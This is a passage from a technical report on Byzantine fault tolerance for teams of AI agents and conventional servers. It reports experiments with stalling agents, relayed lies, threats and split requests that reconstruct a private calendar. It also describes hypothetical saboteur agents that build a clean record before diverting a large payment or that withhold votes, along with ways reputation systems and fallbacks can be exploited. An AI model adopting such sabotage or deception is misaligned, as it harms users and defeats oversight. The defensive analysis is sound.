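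| Assistants and channel | GPT-5.4 only, all honest | GPT-5.4 only, one staller | Opus 4.8 professor, all honest | Opus 4.8 professor, one staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, private | 70% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| 5, private | 50% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 3, group chat | 90% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 5, group chat | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

Averaged over these four cases, one staller cut the booking rate from 67.5% to 20% for the GPT-5.4 team and from 87.5% to 40% for the mixed team. With seven assistants and a staller, the GPT-5.4 team never booked a meeting in private conversations. In the group chat, it booked one in 10% of runs, compared with 30% for the mixed team.

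The honest rates come from ten runs each, and the rates with a staller are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten runs each. With so few runs, single entries are unreliable. A team with a true success rate of 50% would score 30% or less in about one in six sets of ten runs. But the drop across the table is too large and consistent for chance to explain. The two conditions also define success slightly differently. An honest run succeeded only if everyone agreed on a time, which a staller makes impossible. With a staller present, a run counted as a success if the professor's agent booked a meeting in the requested week and left any decision about postponing it to the professor.

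The staller succeeded because nobody had told the professor's agent how many assistants had to attend. In the GPT-5.4 team, the agent often booked a time with the assistants who were free, then cancelled when the staller objected or asked for a postponement. In the mixed team, it often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead without the missing person. Both agents treated full attendance as required, or at least possibly required. The quorum was in effect all n participants, so any one of them could block the meeting. A rule that four of five assistants are enough would have let the agent proceed without judging whether the staller's excuse was true.

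Such a rule also excludes people who really are busy. That may be acceptable for a staff meeting, but not if the absent person is the only one allowed to approve a payment. By the definitions used here, a false excuse is a Byzantine fault because it is a false message, but nobody can tell it from an honest refusal without seeing the person's calendar.

Stalling is also harder to detect because honest teams fail too, so someone investigating a missed meeting would have many innocent explanations to consider. In the GPT-5.4 team with five assistants and private conversations, half the meetings failed whether or not a staller was present. When Chugh and colleagues ran honest teams whose agents kept a separate context for each conversation, the mixed team failed every time it had more than one assistant to schedule, because the professor's agent could not combine what it had learned in different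 conversations. Some agents exchanged messages endlessly without settling on a time, and some gave different assistants different times. In the group chat, agents wrote replies before they had read the latest message, so proposals kept changing. One professor's agent kept waiting for availability that the assistants had already sent.

### Lies passed on in good faith

The same researchers tested false claims. A user told their agent that another person's appointment had been cancelled, and the agent passed this on as fact. The receiving agent was supposed to keep the appointment unless it could verify the claim. When every agent ran GPT-5.4, the deception succeeded in all runs, whether the target was the professor's agent or a student's. When the professor's agent ran Opus 4.8, the deception succeeded in 20% of runs against that agent and 30% against the student's. Chugh and colleagues had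 refined their prompts on the GPT-5.4 team, so they expect that further refinement might raise the Opus 4.8 rates.

The models refused direct requests to lie, but the deception still happened because the agent that delivered the lie had no reason to think it was false, and so behaved like an honest agent with bad information. Threats worked less often. When a student's agent threatened to report the professor for discrimination unless the meeting took priority, the threat succeeded in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 10% with Opus 4.8.

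Several agents can also divide a harmful request into harmless parts. In another test, five students' agents each asked when the professor was free on a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers. The adversary reconstructed the professor's week in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 30% with Opus 4.8. The other runs failed because agents made mistakes in reporting or relaying the information. Caution played little part, since the professor's agent disclosed the professor's availability and named the appointments in every run.

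Chugh and colleagues propose what they call a social harness, a layer of software between each agent and the agents of other people. It has five parts:

| Layer | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Sign every message, so that no agent can write in another's name |
| Communication | Deliver messages reliably and in order, and settle who speaks next before any agent writes a reply |
| Personal firewall | Check each incoming message for its format, the sender's authority and the user's own policies |
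| Shared norms | Fix in advance who may speak, how many participants are enough and who may postpone |
| Institutions | Keep signed records, investigate complaints and withdraw access |

The identity and communication layers would not stop the staller, because it uses its own name and replies in turn, but the shared norms would if they set a quorum. A personal firewall could reject a cancellation notice from someone with no authority over the appointment. It would have more trouble with five separate questions about availability, because each is reasonable. Chugh and colleagues leave such collusion to the institutions.

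The harness is still a design, and its authors have not yet measured what it would prevent or how much overhead it would add. They expect delays from taking turns and from checking every message with a model. Turn-taking also brings back the slow-leader problem, because an agent can use nearly all of the time allotted for its turn. Chugh and colleagues require that no agent be able to deny others a turn forever, but as with PBFT, guaranteeing an eventual turn does not limit the wait.

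### Errors that push a system into a weaker mode

Many systems have a fast procedure for normal conditions and a slower or less strict one for trouble. An attacker who can cause the right kind of trouble can choose which one runs. Clement and colleagues measured this for protocols whose alternative procedure is slow. They compared peak throughput without faults to throughput when one faulty client sent carefully constructed requests:

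| Protocol | No faults (requests a second) | One faulty client |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 |

To save time, clients in the older protocols attached a separate authentication code for each replica instead of one signature that all of them could check. This let a faulty client send codes that some replicas accepted and others rejected. The replicas then disagreed about whether the request was genuine and had to follow a slow procedure to resolve it. To an observer, a bad code could look like the result of a corrupted message.

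Aardvark requires a signature, which is valid for every replica or for none. Because signatures take longer to check, a replica first checks an authentication code on the signed message and discards the message if the code is wrong. If the code is right but the signature is wrong, ordinary corruption cannot explain the mismatch, and the replica ignores the sender for ten minutes. The ban expires so that a repaired machine can return.

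When agent systems can't complete a check, they often fall back to a weaker one instead of waiting longer. Suppose the payment service needs approval from three of its four reviewers, but lets a single reviewer decide if no quorum forms within two hours. Anyone who can keep two reviewers silent for that long then needs only one approval. The silence is a benign fault, and the system handles it as designed. Cloudflare's 2020 outage involved no attacker, but automatic recovery still did more damage than the original fault.

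Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe a similar danger in human approval. Some workflows automatically carry out an action that nobody reviews in time, so a risky request made on a Friday evening may run before anyone returns on Monday. They recommend that an unanswered request should fail or go to someone else, and that riskier actions should have longer deadlines. For the payment service, that means leaving the change uninstalled. An attacker could still delay a security fix, but could no longer get a harmful change installed by waiting.

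Nguyen and colleagues list this threat but don't measure it. They used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats, had a specialist review them, and organised the results into 193 main items. They then scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover those items, not on how often attacks succeed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail. Aardvark's measurements therefore remain the firmest evidence on provoked fallbacks, although they concern conventional servers.

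### Good conduct until the stakes are high

An agent can also behave correctly until one decision makes betrayal worthwhile. Suppose a payment agent handles 999 payments of $100 correctly, then diverts the next one, of $500,000. It has handled 99.9% of the payments correctly but diverted 83% of the money. If it then blames a misread account number, its record makes that excuse more believable.

Even a long clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems when an agent may be choosing when to fail. If the agent deliberately makes errors only on payments above $10,000, a record with no payments that large gives no upper bound on its error rate for them.

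*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related threat model, in which compromised agents gradually turn Byzantine, but gives no measured rate of defection. PBFT can outvote a faulty replica without first detecting it, so the survey is too broad in arguing that gradual change defeats the threshold-based detection on which classical Byzantine fault tolerance relies. PBFT's limit of f faulty replicas includes any replica that follows the protocol for years and then sends a single false message. Lee and colleagues likewise count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any single round.

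The argument applies better to systems that give more influence to agents with good records. If a reviewer's vote gains weight with each correct verdict, or if trusted agents need fewer approvals to act, a patient attacker can earn the power to decide alone. The survey is also right that the number of compromised agents can grow during operation and may exceed f, for example when a malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next.

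For the payment agent, a fixed rule is safer than a better reputation score. The service could require the same number of approvals for every payment above $10,000, however reliable the agent has been. It could also cap the total the agent may pay out in a day, so an attacker cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large payment into small ones.

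## What the record can show about accident and intent

A record of signed messages can prove that an agent broke the protocol, but it rarely shows why. Even a complete record cannot prove some breaches, because an agent that stays silent produces no signed message.

Suppose reviewer C sends A a signed "approve" for change 212 and sends B a signed "reject". Once A and B compare verdicts, they can show both to anyone, and no delay or lost packet could explain the conflict. Without signatures, A would have only B's word for what C told B, and vice versa. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argue for detectors that can settle disputes in which two nodes accuse each other of failing.

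A missing verdict proves nothing while it may still be on its way, and under partial synchrony nobody knows when that possibility ends. But a proven breach also leaves the motive open:

| In the record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting verdicts signed by C | Someone with C's key signed both | Whether C lied, restarted without its memory or had its key stolen |
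| An output that C's deterministic program does not produce from the logged inputs | C did not run that program correctly | Whether a hardware fault, a bad update or an attacker changed the result |
| No verdict by the deadline | The recipient had not received one by then | Whether C crashed, the network was slow or C withheld it |
| A signed approval of a harmful change | C approved the change | Whether C made an honest mistake |

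### How PeerReview collects proof

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, present a system that gathers this kind of proof automatically. In the payment service, it would check C as follows:

1. C logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash, so altering an old entry changes every later hash.
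2. When C sends a message, it attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash. This commits C to that entry and to everything before it. The recipient returns a signed acknowledgement, which commits it to having received the message.
3. Recipients forward C's signed statements to its witnesses, a set of other nodes that check C.
4. The witnesses regularly ask C for the part of its log that these statements cover. If C keeps one log for A and another for B, no single chain of hashes can match both, and the mismatch is proof of a fault.
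5. Each witness then replays the log. It starts a reference copy of C's program from a saved state, gives it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. The program is deterministic, so any difference proves a fault.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it for themselves.

A node is permanently exposed once another node holds proof that it misbehaved. If it has merely failed to acknowledge a message or hand over part of its log, it is suspected instead. The witnesses forward the unanswered request to the suspect, which can clear itself at any time by answering. Until it does, correct nodes can refuse to deal with it. If at least one of a node's witnesses is correct, every breach by that node that affects a correct node eventually leads to exposure or lasting suspicion, though sometimes of an accomplice that passed on the effects. A correct node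 is never exposed, and any suspicion of it eventually ends.

Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview cannot expose a node that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one. It will also never expose a saboteur that delays its verdicts but eventually answers every request. PeerReview detects faults only after they have affected a correct node, which is too late if a cash machine has already paid out.

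Replay checks whether a node followed the rules, not whether the rules were adequate. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system that lets users choose how much space to contribute. A user who offers none breaks no rule, so PeerReview can expose freeloaders only if the protocol sets a minimum. Replay also doesn't check whether information from outside the system is accurate. If a faulty weather station logs a light breeze as a gale, replay will show no fault as long as the program processed that reading correctly.

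The number of witnesses each node needs depends on how certain detection has to be. With 100 nodes, of which up to 10% may be faulty, each node needs ten witnesses to guarantee that a correct node checks it. If the designers accept a 1% risk that some node has only faulty witnesses, the formula in the paper gives four witnesses per node.

### Replaying an agent whose output varies

PeerReview assumes that a correct node always produces the same output from the same inputs. If node C calls a language model and a witness's replay returns "reject" where the log shows "approve", the difference does not prove that C misbehaved, because an honest C might have given either answer.

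Logging can restore part of the proof. If C records each model reply as an input, a witness can replay the ordinary code around the model without calling the model again. (Abnormal's agents already store model replies so they can recover from crashes.) The replay would expose C if its model returned "reject" and C sent "approve". As with the weather station, it would not show that the logged reply was genuine. The model provider could sign each reply together with the prompt and the model version. Even then, C could ask the same question ten times and log only the answer it wanted, so the provider would also have to number C's requests.

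Developers can also try to make the model repeatable by fixing its sampling, the random choice among possible next words. They usually set the temperature, which controls how much the choice varies, to zero and fix the random seed. But the rest of the system must be repeatable too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state in five copies with the same seed, then ran a fixed program from it. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

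The snapshots had not recorded how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every replay matched the original. An investigator who only compared replays with one another would have missed the error and might have blamed the agent for any difference from the original. The test did not use a language model, and the researchers warn that exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. It was unavailable on the one hosted service they tried.

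Without exact replay, a witness can still estimate how unusual an answer was. If it gives change 212 to the same model 300 times and never gets "approve", it can conclude with 95% confidence that an honest C would have approved the change at most about 1% of the time. C's approval is then grounds for suspicion but not proof, since an honest reviewer that issues thousands of verdicts will give some answers that rare.

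### From four missed votes to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should raise suspicion. Suppose one agent in 100 is a saboteur, and that honest agents miss 2% of decisive votes (those needed to form a quorum) while saboteurs miss 25%. Suppose also that misses are independent, and that an agent has missed four of its last 20 decisive votes.

- A saboteur misses exactly four of 20 with probability 4,845 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75¹⁶, or about 19%.
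- An honest agent does so with probability 4,845 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.056%.

There are 4,845 ways to choose which four votes the agent missed. Among 10,000 agents, about 19 of the 100 saboteurs and between five and six of the 9,900 honest agents would miss exactly four votes. The probability that an agent with four misses is a saboteur is therefore 19 out of about 24.5, or 77%, up from 1% before anyone looked at its record.

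A saboteur that misses only 2% of decisive votes produces every possible record exactly as often as an honest agent does. The probability of sabotage therefore stays at 1%, however long the record grows.

The 77% also depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If only one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, the probability is 25%.
- If honest agents miss 5% of decisive votes instead of 2%, it is 13%.
- If one agent in 100 has suffered an outage that made it miss four votes in a row, it is about 20%.
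- If another 1% of agents are honest but have poor connections and also miss 25%, it is 44%.

In the last case, a record of missed votes cannot distinguish saboteurs from agents with poor connections. The calculation identifies agents that miss many votes, and calling them saboteurs assumes that only hostile agents do so.

### The cost of excluding honest agents

A stricter rule for exclusion catches more saboteurs but also removes more honest agents. With the original assumptions and 10,000 agents, the results after 20 decisive votes would be:

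| Misses that lead to exclusion | Saboteurs excluded, of 100 | Honest agents excluded, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 98 | 593 |
| 3 or more | 91 | 70 |
| 4 or more | 77 | 6 |
| 5 or more | 59 | Fewer than 1 |

Lowering the threshold from four misses to two would catch 21 more saboteurs but also exclude 587 more honest agents. For an agent with exactly four misses, the odds of sabotage are 3.4 to one, so exclusion makes sense only if wrongly removing an honest agent is less than about 3.4 times as harmful as keeping a saboteur.

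Wrongful exclusion can seriously weaken a small group. Suppose the payment service has four reviewers and a quorum of three, and it expels the honest but overloaded D while C is the saboteur. The remaining three are too few to tolerate a Byzantine reviewer, whatever quorum they use. An attacker who knows the expulsion rule could also disrupt D's connection until the service expels D.

The service is safer if it excludes a node permanently only on proof and responds to suspicion with measures it can reverse. PeerReview isolates a suspect only until it responds, although Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that a human operator could revoke the certificates of nodes that have been under suspicion for a long time. The payment service could replace a suspect with a reviewer that uses another provider. This would keep the number of reviewers at four and help whether C was hostile or its provider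 was unreliable.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs annotated by people. The correct answer for each run is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

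Annotating runs by hand is slow, so later projects generate the labels automatically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produced more than 2,000 labelled runs in two ways. For failed runs, a model given the right answer corrected one step at a time, starting from the first, and reran the rest after each correction until the task succeeded. For successful runs, the researchers inserted an error and kept the run if it then failed. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to *Who&When*, contains 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then injects an error.

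The step-by-step correction method can give false results by chance if the rest of the run varies. Suppose a system would succeed on 30% of reruns without any correction. Even if the first three steps were all sound, the method would then report a decisive error among them in 66% of cases. Rerunning the task without a correction would show how often it succeeds by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of control, and found that none of the existing methods they examined reports how closely its replays match the original run.

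Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, compared methods on several benchmarks. Their own method trains a small network to find the responsible step from the internal activations of a language model. The table gives the share of runs in which each method picked the right step:

| Benchmark (runs tested) | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams (124) | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
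| Who&When, handcrafted teams (58) | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent (85) | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One (90) | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K (163) | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro (1,251) | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

These results are better than those from 2025, when Zhang and colleagues reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. But ReCast's two highest scores came after training on other runs from the same benchmark. On the first four test sets, where it trained on separate data, it picked the wrong step more often than the right one. Some of the sets are also small, and on the handcrafted teams ReCast leads the next-best method by about five runs.

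Injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the files can reveal where the errors were inserted. *BLADE* (2026) therefore removed the benchmark metadata that showed these locations before running its experiments.

Better logs also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a dataset built from 220 failed runs that records what each agent received as well as what it produced. With complete logs and the correct answer to the task, the best method without reruns named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the step score to 33.3%. Without reruns, the step score fell to about 17% when the agents' inputs and the system description were removed. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in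 at least 21% of the Who&When runs.

### Cause, responsibility and intention

The answer also depends on what counts as a cause. Suppose the proposer in the payment service invents a test result and the reviewer assigned to check it doesn't notice. Under the Who&When definition, the proposer caused the failure, because correcting its step would have prevented the harm. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the system could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the invented result. Even with an agreed definition, Chen and colleagues' expert annotators did not always choose the same step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible agent.

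Sometimes an agent fails because the task is flawed, for instance when its tests reject correct solutions. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which uses an AI judge to decide whether the agent or the task was to blame. The best version, which could run code and tests, reached an agreement of 0.833 with human judgements, compared with 0.929 between humans. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes, an error that would help a saboteur.

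None of these benchmarks records whether an agent meant to cause the failure. The gap is clearest in *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which produced 9,533 failed runs by having a language model tamper with an agent's instructions or replies on tasks that the system had solved without interference. Every failure was therefore deliberate, but the agent named in the label had no part in planning it. The label gives that agent and one or more error types from Cemri and colleagues' list of 14, such as skipping a required check. A method could score perfectly on this benchmark without being able to distinguish sabotage from accident.

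Even the type of error was hard to identify. Kong and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both wrong identifications and missed ones and has a maximum of 100. Their best model scored 76.5 for naming the faulty agents, 27.5 for naming the error types and 16.6 for matching agents to errors. On Who&When, the scores were 51.1, 9.9 and 4.0.

An investigator could look for evidence of intent by changing what the agent believes is at stake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring an agent to an earlier state, altering only the history it sees and letting it continue. If C fell silent on a security fix, the investigator could restore C to the moment before and present the fix as routine maintenance of the same length and difficulty. If C then voted promptly in nearly every run, but fell silent again when given the original description, its silence would depend on the stated purpose of the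 change. An overloaded server could not explain that pattern. The test would still not reveal who had given C that tendency, and it would find nothing if someone outside the model was holding back C's votes.

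## Protocols with separate allowances for the two kinds of fault

Records seldom show why an agent failed, so a designer cannot count on telling saboteurs from broken machines. The designer can still assume separate limits on how many agents fall silent and how many lie. PBFT has a single limit, f, and treats every fault as Byzantine, so ten replicas can tolerate at most three faults, even if all three are crashes. Protocols with separate limits need fewer replicas to tolerate the same total number of faults, provided the faults occur in the mix the designer expected.

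### Three classes of fault in flight computers

Under the classical rule, four processors survive one fault and seven survive two. A fifth or sixth processor doesn't let the system survive another fault, and Lincoln and Rushby (1993) point out in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* that it lowers reliability, because there is more equipment to fail. This matters in flight control, their field of interest. The rule's result also seems wrong, since six processors can survive more crashes than four.

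Thambidurai and Park proposed a "hybrid" fault model in 1988 that puts the extra processors to use. As in the Byzantine generals problem, a transmitter sends a value to several receivers, which relay it to one another and vote. The model has three classes of fault:

- A benign fault produces a value that is missing or visibly corrupt, for example because it fails a checksum. Every working receiver can see that something is wrong.
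- A symmetric fault gives every receiver the same wrong value in valid form.
- An asymmetric fault can give different values to different receivers. This is the full Byzantine fault.

Their algorithm is meant to work if

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a

where n is the number of processors, a, s and b are the numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults, and m is the number of rounds in which receivers relay what they received. A benign fault costs one processor, because the others discard its value before they vote. A symmetric fault costs two, the faulty processor and an honest one to cancel its vote. An asymmetric fault also costs a round of relaying, which brings its price to three, as in the classical rule. The system must be synchronous.

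With six processors and one round of relaying, the system can survive any one row of this table:

| Asymmetric faults | Symmetric faults | Benign faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

The formula would allow only four faults in the last row, but Lincoln and Rushby proved separately that five are tolerable if all are benign.

### A proof that was wrong

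Thambidurai and Park published a proof that their algorithm was correct. Lincoln and Rushby tried to check the proof with PVS, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and found that the algorithm fails in a very simple case. In the payment service, the equivalent case has a proposer and four reviewers, with one benign and one asymmetric fault. The formula permits these faults, because 2 + 1 + 1 is less than five.

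1. The proposer has a benign fault, and change 212 reaches all four reviewers visibly corrupt.
2. A, B and D each record an error and report it to the others.
3. C is Byzantine. It sends A, B and D three different changes and claims to have received each from the proposer.
4. A now holds three error marks (its own, B's and D's) and one change from C. The algorithm tells it to discard error marks before voting, so only C's change remains.
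5. B and D do the same, and three regions install three different changes.

The algorithm used the same mark for a broken reviewer's value, which the vote should ignore, and a working reviewer's report that the proposer was broken, which the vote should count. Adding reviewers would not help, because the honest ones would all report errors and the vote would ignore those reports.

Lincoln and Rushby first tried to repair the protocol by adding one extra mark, "reported error", but a Byzantine transmitter could send that mark itself and split the receivers. Several similar repairs were also wrong, even though they had written convincing paper proofs for them. The version they finally verified with PVS keeps the same formula. In it, a reviewer wraps whatever it passes on, so "I report an error" differs from an error, and "I report that B reports an error" differs again. The vote discards only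 unwrapped errors. In the example, A, B and D each count three reports of an error against one invented change and correctly conclude that the proposer failed.

The repaired algorithm still counts some ordinary faults as more serious ones. If C crashes after sending its verdict to A but before sending it to B, A and B have received different things, so the crash counts as asymmetric and uses as much of the fault allowance as if C had sent them conflicting verdicts. A broken link between two processors also counts as an asymmetric fault in the sender or a symmetric one in the receiver.

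### UpRight

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009), by several of the researchers behind Aardvark, takes a simpler approach that also works under partial synchrony. It divides faults into omission failures, which include crashes, and commission failures, which include all others. The system stays "up" despite up to u failures in total, and stays "right" as long as no more than r failures are commission failures. It needs 2u + r + 1 replicas.

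The formula follows from the same overlap argument as 3f + 1. Two quorums of n − u replicas share at least n − 2u members, and this overlap must exceed r instead of f. The smallest such n is 2u + r + 1, which gives quorums of u + r + 1.

With u = 3 and r = 1, the system needs 2 × 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 replicas and a quorum of five. It survives three crashes, or two crashes and one Byzantine fault. If all three faults could be Byzantine, it would need 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 replicas. Setting r to zero gives the usual count for crashes, and setting it equal to u gives the usual Byzantine count. A system that already tolerates u crashes therefore needs one more replica for each of those faults that could be Byzantine.

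UpRight also separates the replicas that order requests from those that execute them, and only u + r + 1 replicas have to execute requests. This could matter a good deal for AI agents, because in the eight-replica system, eight machines could order the requests with ordinary code while only five called a language model. This assumes that the models' answers can match, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt.

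Clement and colleagues modified two widely used systems that had tolerated only crashes so that they could tolerate commissions as well. The throughput of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, fell 31%, from 15,645 to 10,823 operations a second. HDFS, a distributed file system, lost 4% of its read speed and 30% of its write speed. Clement and colleagues justify a small r by arguing that omissions are probably more common than commissions, and that the commissions worth tolerating are isolated accidents such as lost disk sectors.

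### Basilic

Blockchains suggest the opposite priority. Their operators earn rewards by keeping machines running, so they have little reason to go silent, but they may gain a lot by causing a disagreement that lets them steal assets. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, therefore separate three kinds of faulty process:

- t Byzantine processes, which may do anything.
- d deceitful processes, which send conflicting messages that help to cause a disagreement but otherwise follow the protocol.
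- q benign processes, which have any fault that never involves such conflicting messages.

They prove that consensus under partial synchrony is possible only if n > 3t + d + 2q, and present a family of protocols that achieves it. Each protocol in the family has a voting threshold h, the number of processes a replica must hear from before it proceeds. The threshold has to meet two conditions:

- h ≤ n − q − t, so that the protocol can finish when the benign and Byzantine processes are silent.
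- h > (n + d + t) / 2, so that the deceitful and Byzantine processes cannot help two groups of honest ones reach the threshold for different values.

A suitable h exists only if n − q − t > (n + d + t) / 2, or equivalently n > 3t + d + 2q. With t = 1, d = 1 and q = 2, n must exceed 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so the system needs nine replicas, with a threshold of six. If all four faults could be Byzantine, it would need 13 replicas.

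Tolerating a deceitful process requires only one extra replica because the process's own signed messages expose it. If a phase has not finished when its timer expires, the processes exchange the signed messages they have received. Two conflicting messages from one sender prove fraud, so the others expel the sender, lower the threshold by one and continue. Ten replicas with a threshold of seven can tolerate either three Byzantine processes or six faulty ones, of which three are deceitful and three benign.

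The expulsion rule would also remove an honest agent that restarted without a record of its vote and then voted differently.

For blockchains that can live with temporary disagreement, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli offer a weaker guarantee that requires only n > 2t + d + q. The replicas may decide differently for a while but must eventually agree. That would be little use to the payment service if a region had already sent out the wrong refunds. (Readers who compare the papers should know that *Basilic* swaps the meanings of UpRight's u and r.)

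### What counts as benign

These formulas are hard to compare because their authors sort the same behaviour differently. Here, "benign" describes a component that never sends a false message. Thambidurai and Park's benign class includes corrupt messages that everyone can recognise, and Basilic's includes any fault that doesn't help to cause a disagreement. The definitions give these results for reviewer C:

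| What C does | Thambidurai and Park | UpRight | Basilic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes after telling A but not B | Asymmetric | Omission | Benign |
| Sends everyone unreadable data | Benign | Commission | Benign |
| Knowingly sends everyone the same false verdict | Symmetric | Commission | Benign |
| Tells A "approve" and B "reject" | Asymmetric | Commission | Deceitful, if C otherwise follows the protocol |

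The saboteur in the third row, which approves a harmful change and tells everyone the same thing, counts as benign in Basilic because it threatens neither agreement nor any other property the protocol protects. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli set validity aside because, they argue, each correct process can check it locally. That works for a badly formed transaction, but no reviewer can reliably check locally whether a code change is harmful. He and Yu make a related point about sincere mistakes, which fit neither Basilic's deceitful class nor its benign one.

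### Counters that prevent equivocation

A designer can prevent replicas from equivocating instead of limiting the number of equivocators. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) reviews protocols that give each replica a trusted component, a small device or protected area of the processor that works correctly even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine. In MinBFT, this component signs the replica's messages and numbers them with a counter that only increases, so no two messages get the same number.

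Suppose the payment service has three reviewers, and C again wants to tell A "approve" and B "reject":

1. C asks its trusted component to sign "approve". The component assigns number 47, and C sends the message to A.
2. C asks it to sign "reject". The component cannot reuse 47, so it assigns 48, and C sends that message to B.
3. B has processed C's messages up to 46. It sees a gap and waits for 47.
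4. If C withholds 47, B processes nothing more from C. If C supplies it, B holds two conflicting verdicts and can prove that C is faulty.

In both cases, B does not accept a verdict that differs from the one A received. Hybster, a later protocol, uses a component that attaches a fixed label to each statement, such as "C's verdict on change 212", and signs only one statement under each label. B can then accept a verdict at once without knowing C's earlier messages. If the component's memory survives a restart, the component also stops an agent with amnesia from casting a second, different vote.

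With such counters, 2f + 1 replicas and a quorum of f + 1 are enough, as they are for crashes. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) notes that two quorums may then have only a Byzantine replica in common. The counters prevent that replica from supporting opposite decisions, so tolerating one Byzantine fault requires three replicas instead of four, and MinBFT needs two phases of messages instead of PBFT's three.

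Gupta and others argued in 2023 that using fewer replicas can leave a client without enough replies. Suppose A and C carry out a request while B lags behind. If C stays silent, a client that needs two matching replies will get only A's and may wait indefinitely. Bessani and colleagues respond that some versions of PBFT have the same problem, and that designers can fix it without returning to 3f + 1 replicas.

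The hardware is a more serious worry. Many of these protocols use trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) reports that all known ones have vulnerabilities. If an attacker can make C's counter repeat a number, three reviewers are again too few to stop one equivocator.

### One consistent lie

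A counter proves that C sent everyone the same verdict, but that verdict may still be false. If C approves a harmful change under number 47, its message has a valid signature, leaves no gap in the numbering and conflicts with no other message.

The smaller quorum makes such a lie more dangerous when the votes are judgements about the change. Suppose C always approves harmful changes, while each honest reviewer independently misses 5% of them.

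| Design | Honest mistakes C needs | Harmful changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers with counters, quorum of two | At least one of two | 9.75% |
| Four reviewers, quorum of three | At least two of three | 0.73% |

The fourth reviewer had also guarded against mistakes. A quorum of 2f + 1 has an epistemic allowance of f shared false approvals, while a quorum of f + 1 has an allowance of zero. The three reviewers could require a unanimous vote, but C could then block every change. A designer who adopts trusted counters to save money should therefore use them to agree on the order of changes, and set a separate, stricter rule for accepting a change.

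### XFT

The proof that Byzantine tolerance requires 3f + 1 replicas assumed both that C equivocated and that the network delayed messages between A and B. Liu, Viotti and colleagues (2015), in *XFT*, argue that classical designs assume too powerful an adversary, one that controls both the faulty machines and the whole network. Their model, cross fault tolerance, excludes the worst combinations of machine and network faults and needs only 2t + 1 replicas, where t is the number of faults of all kinds.

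The excluded condition, called "anarchy", occurs when at least one replica has a Byzantine fault and more than t replicas are crashed, Byzantine or partitioned. A partitioned replica is a working one outside the largest group whose members can all reach one another within a known time limit. Outside anarchy, the system is safe, and it makes progress whenever a majority of replicas are correct and can reach one another within that limit.

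| Condition | Raft, three replicas | XFT, three replicas | PBFT, four replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has crashed | Safe and live | Safe and live | Safe and live |
| C has crashed and the link between A and B is slow | Safe, may stall | Safe, may stall | Safe, may stall |
| C lies and the link is normal | No guarantee | Safe and live | Safe and live |
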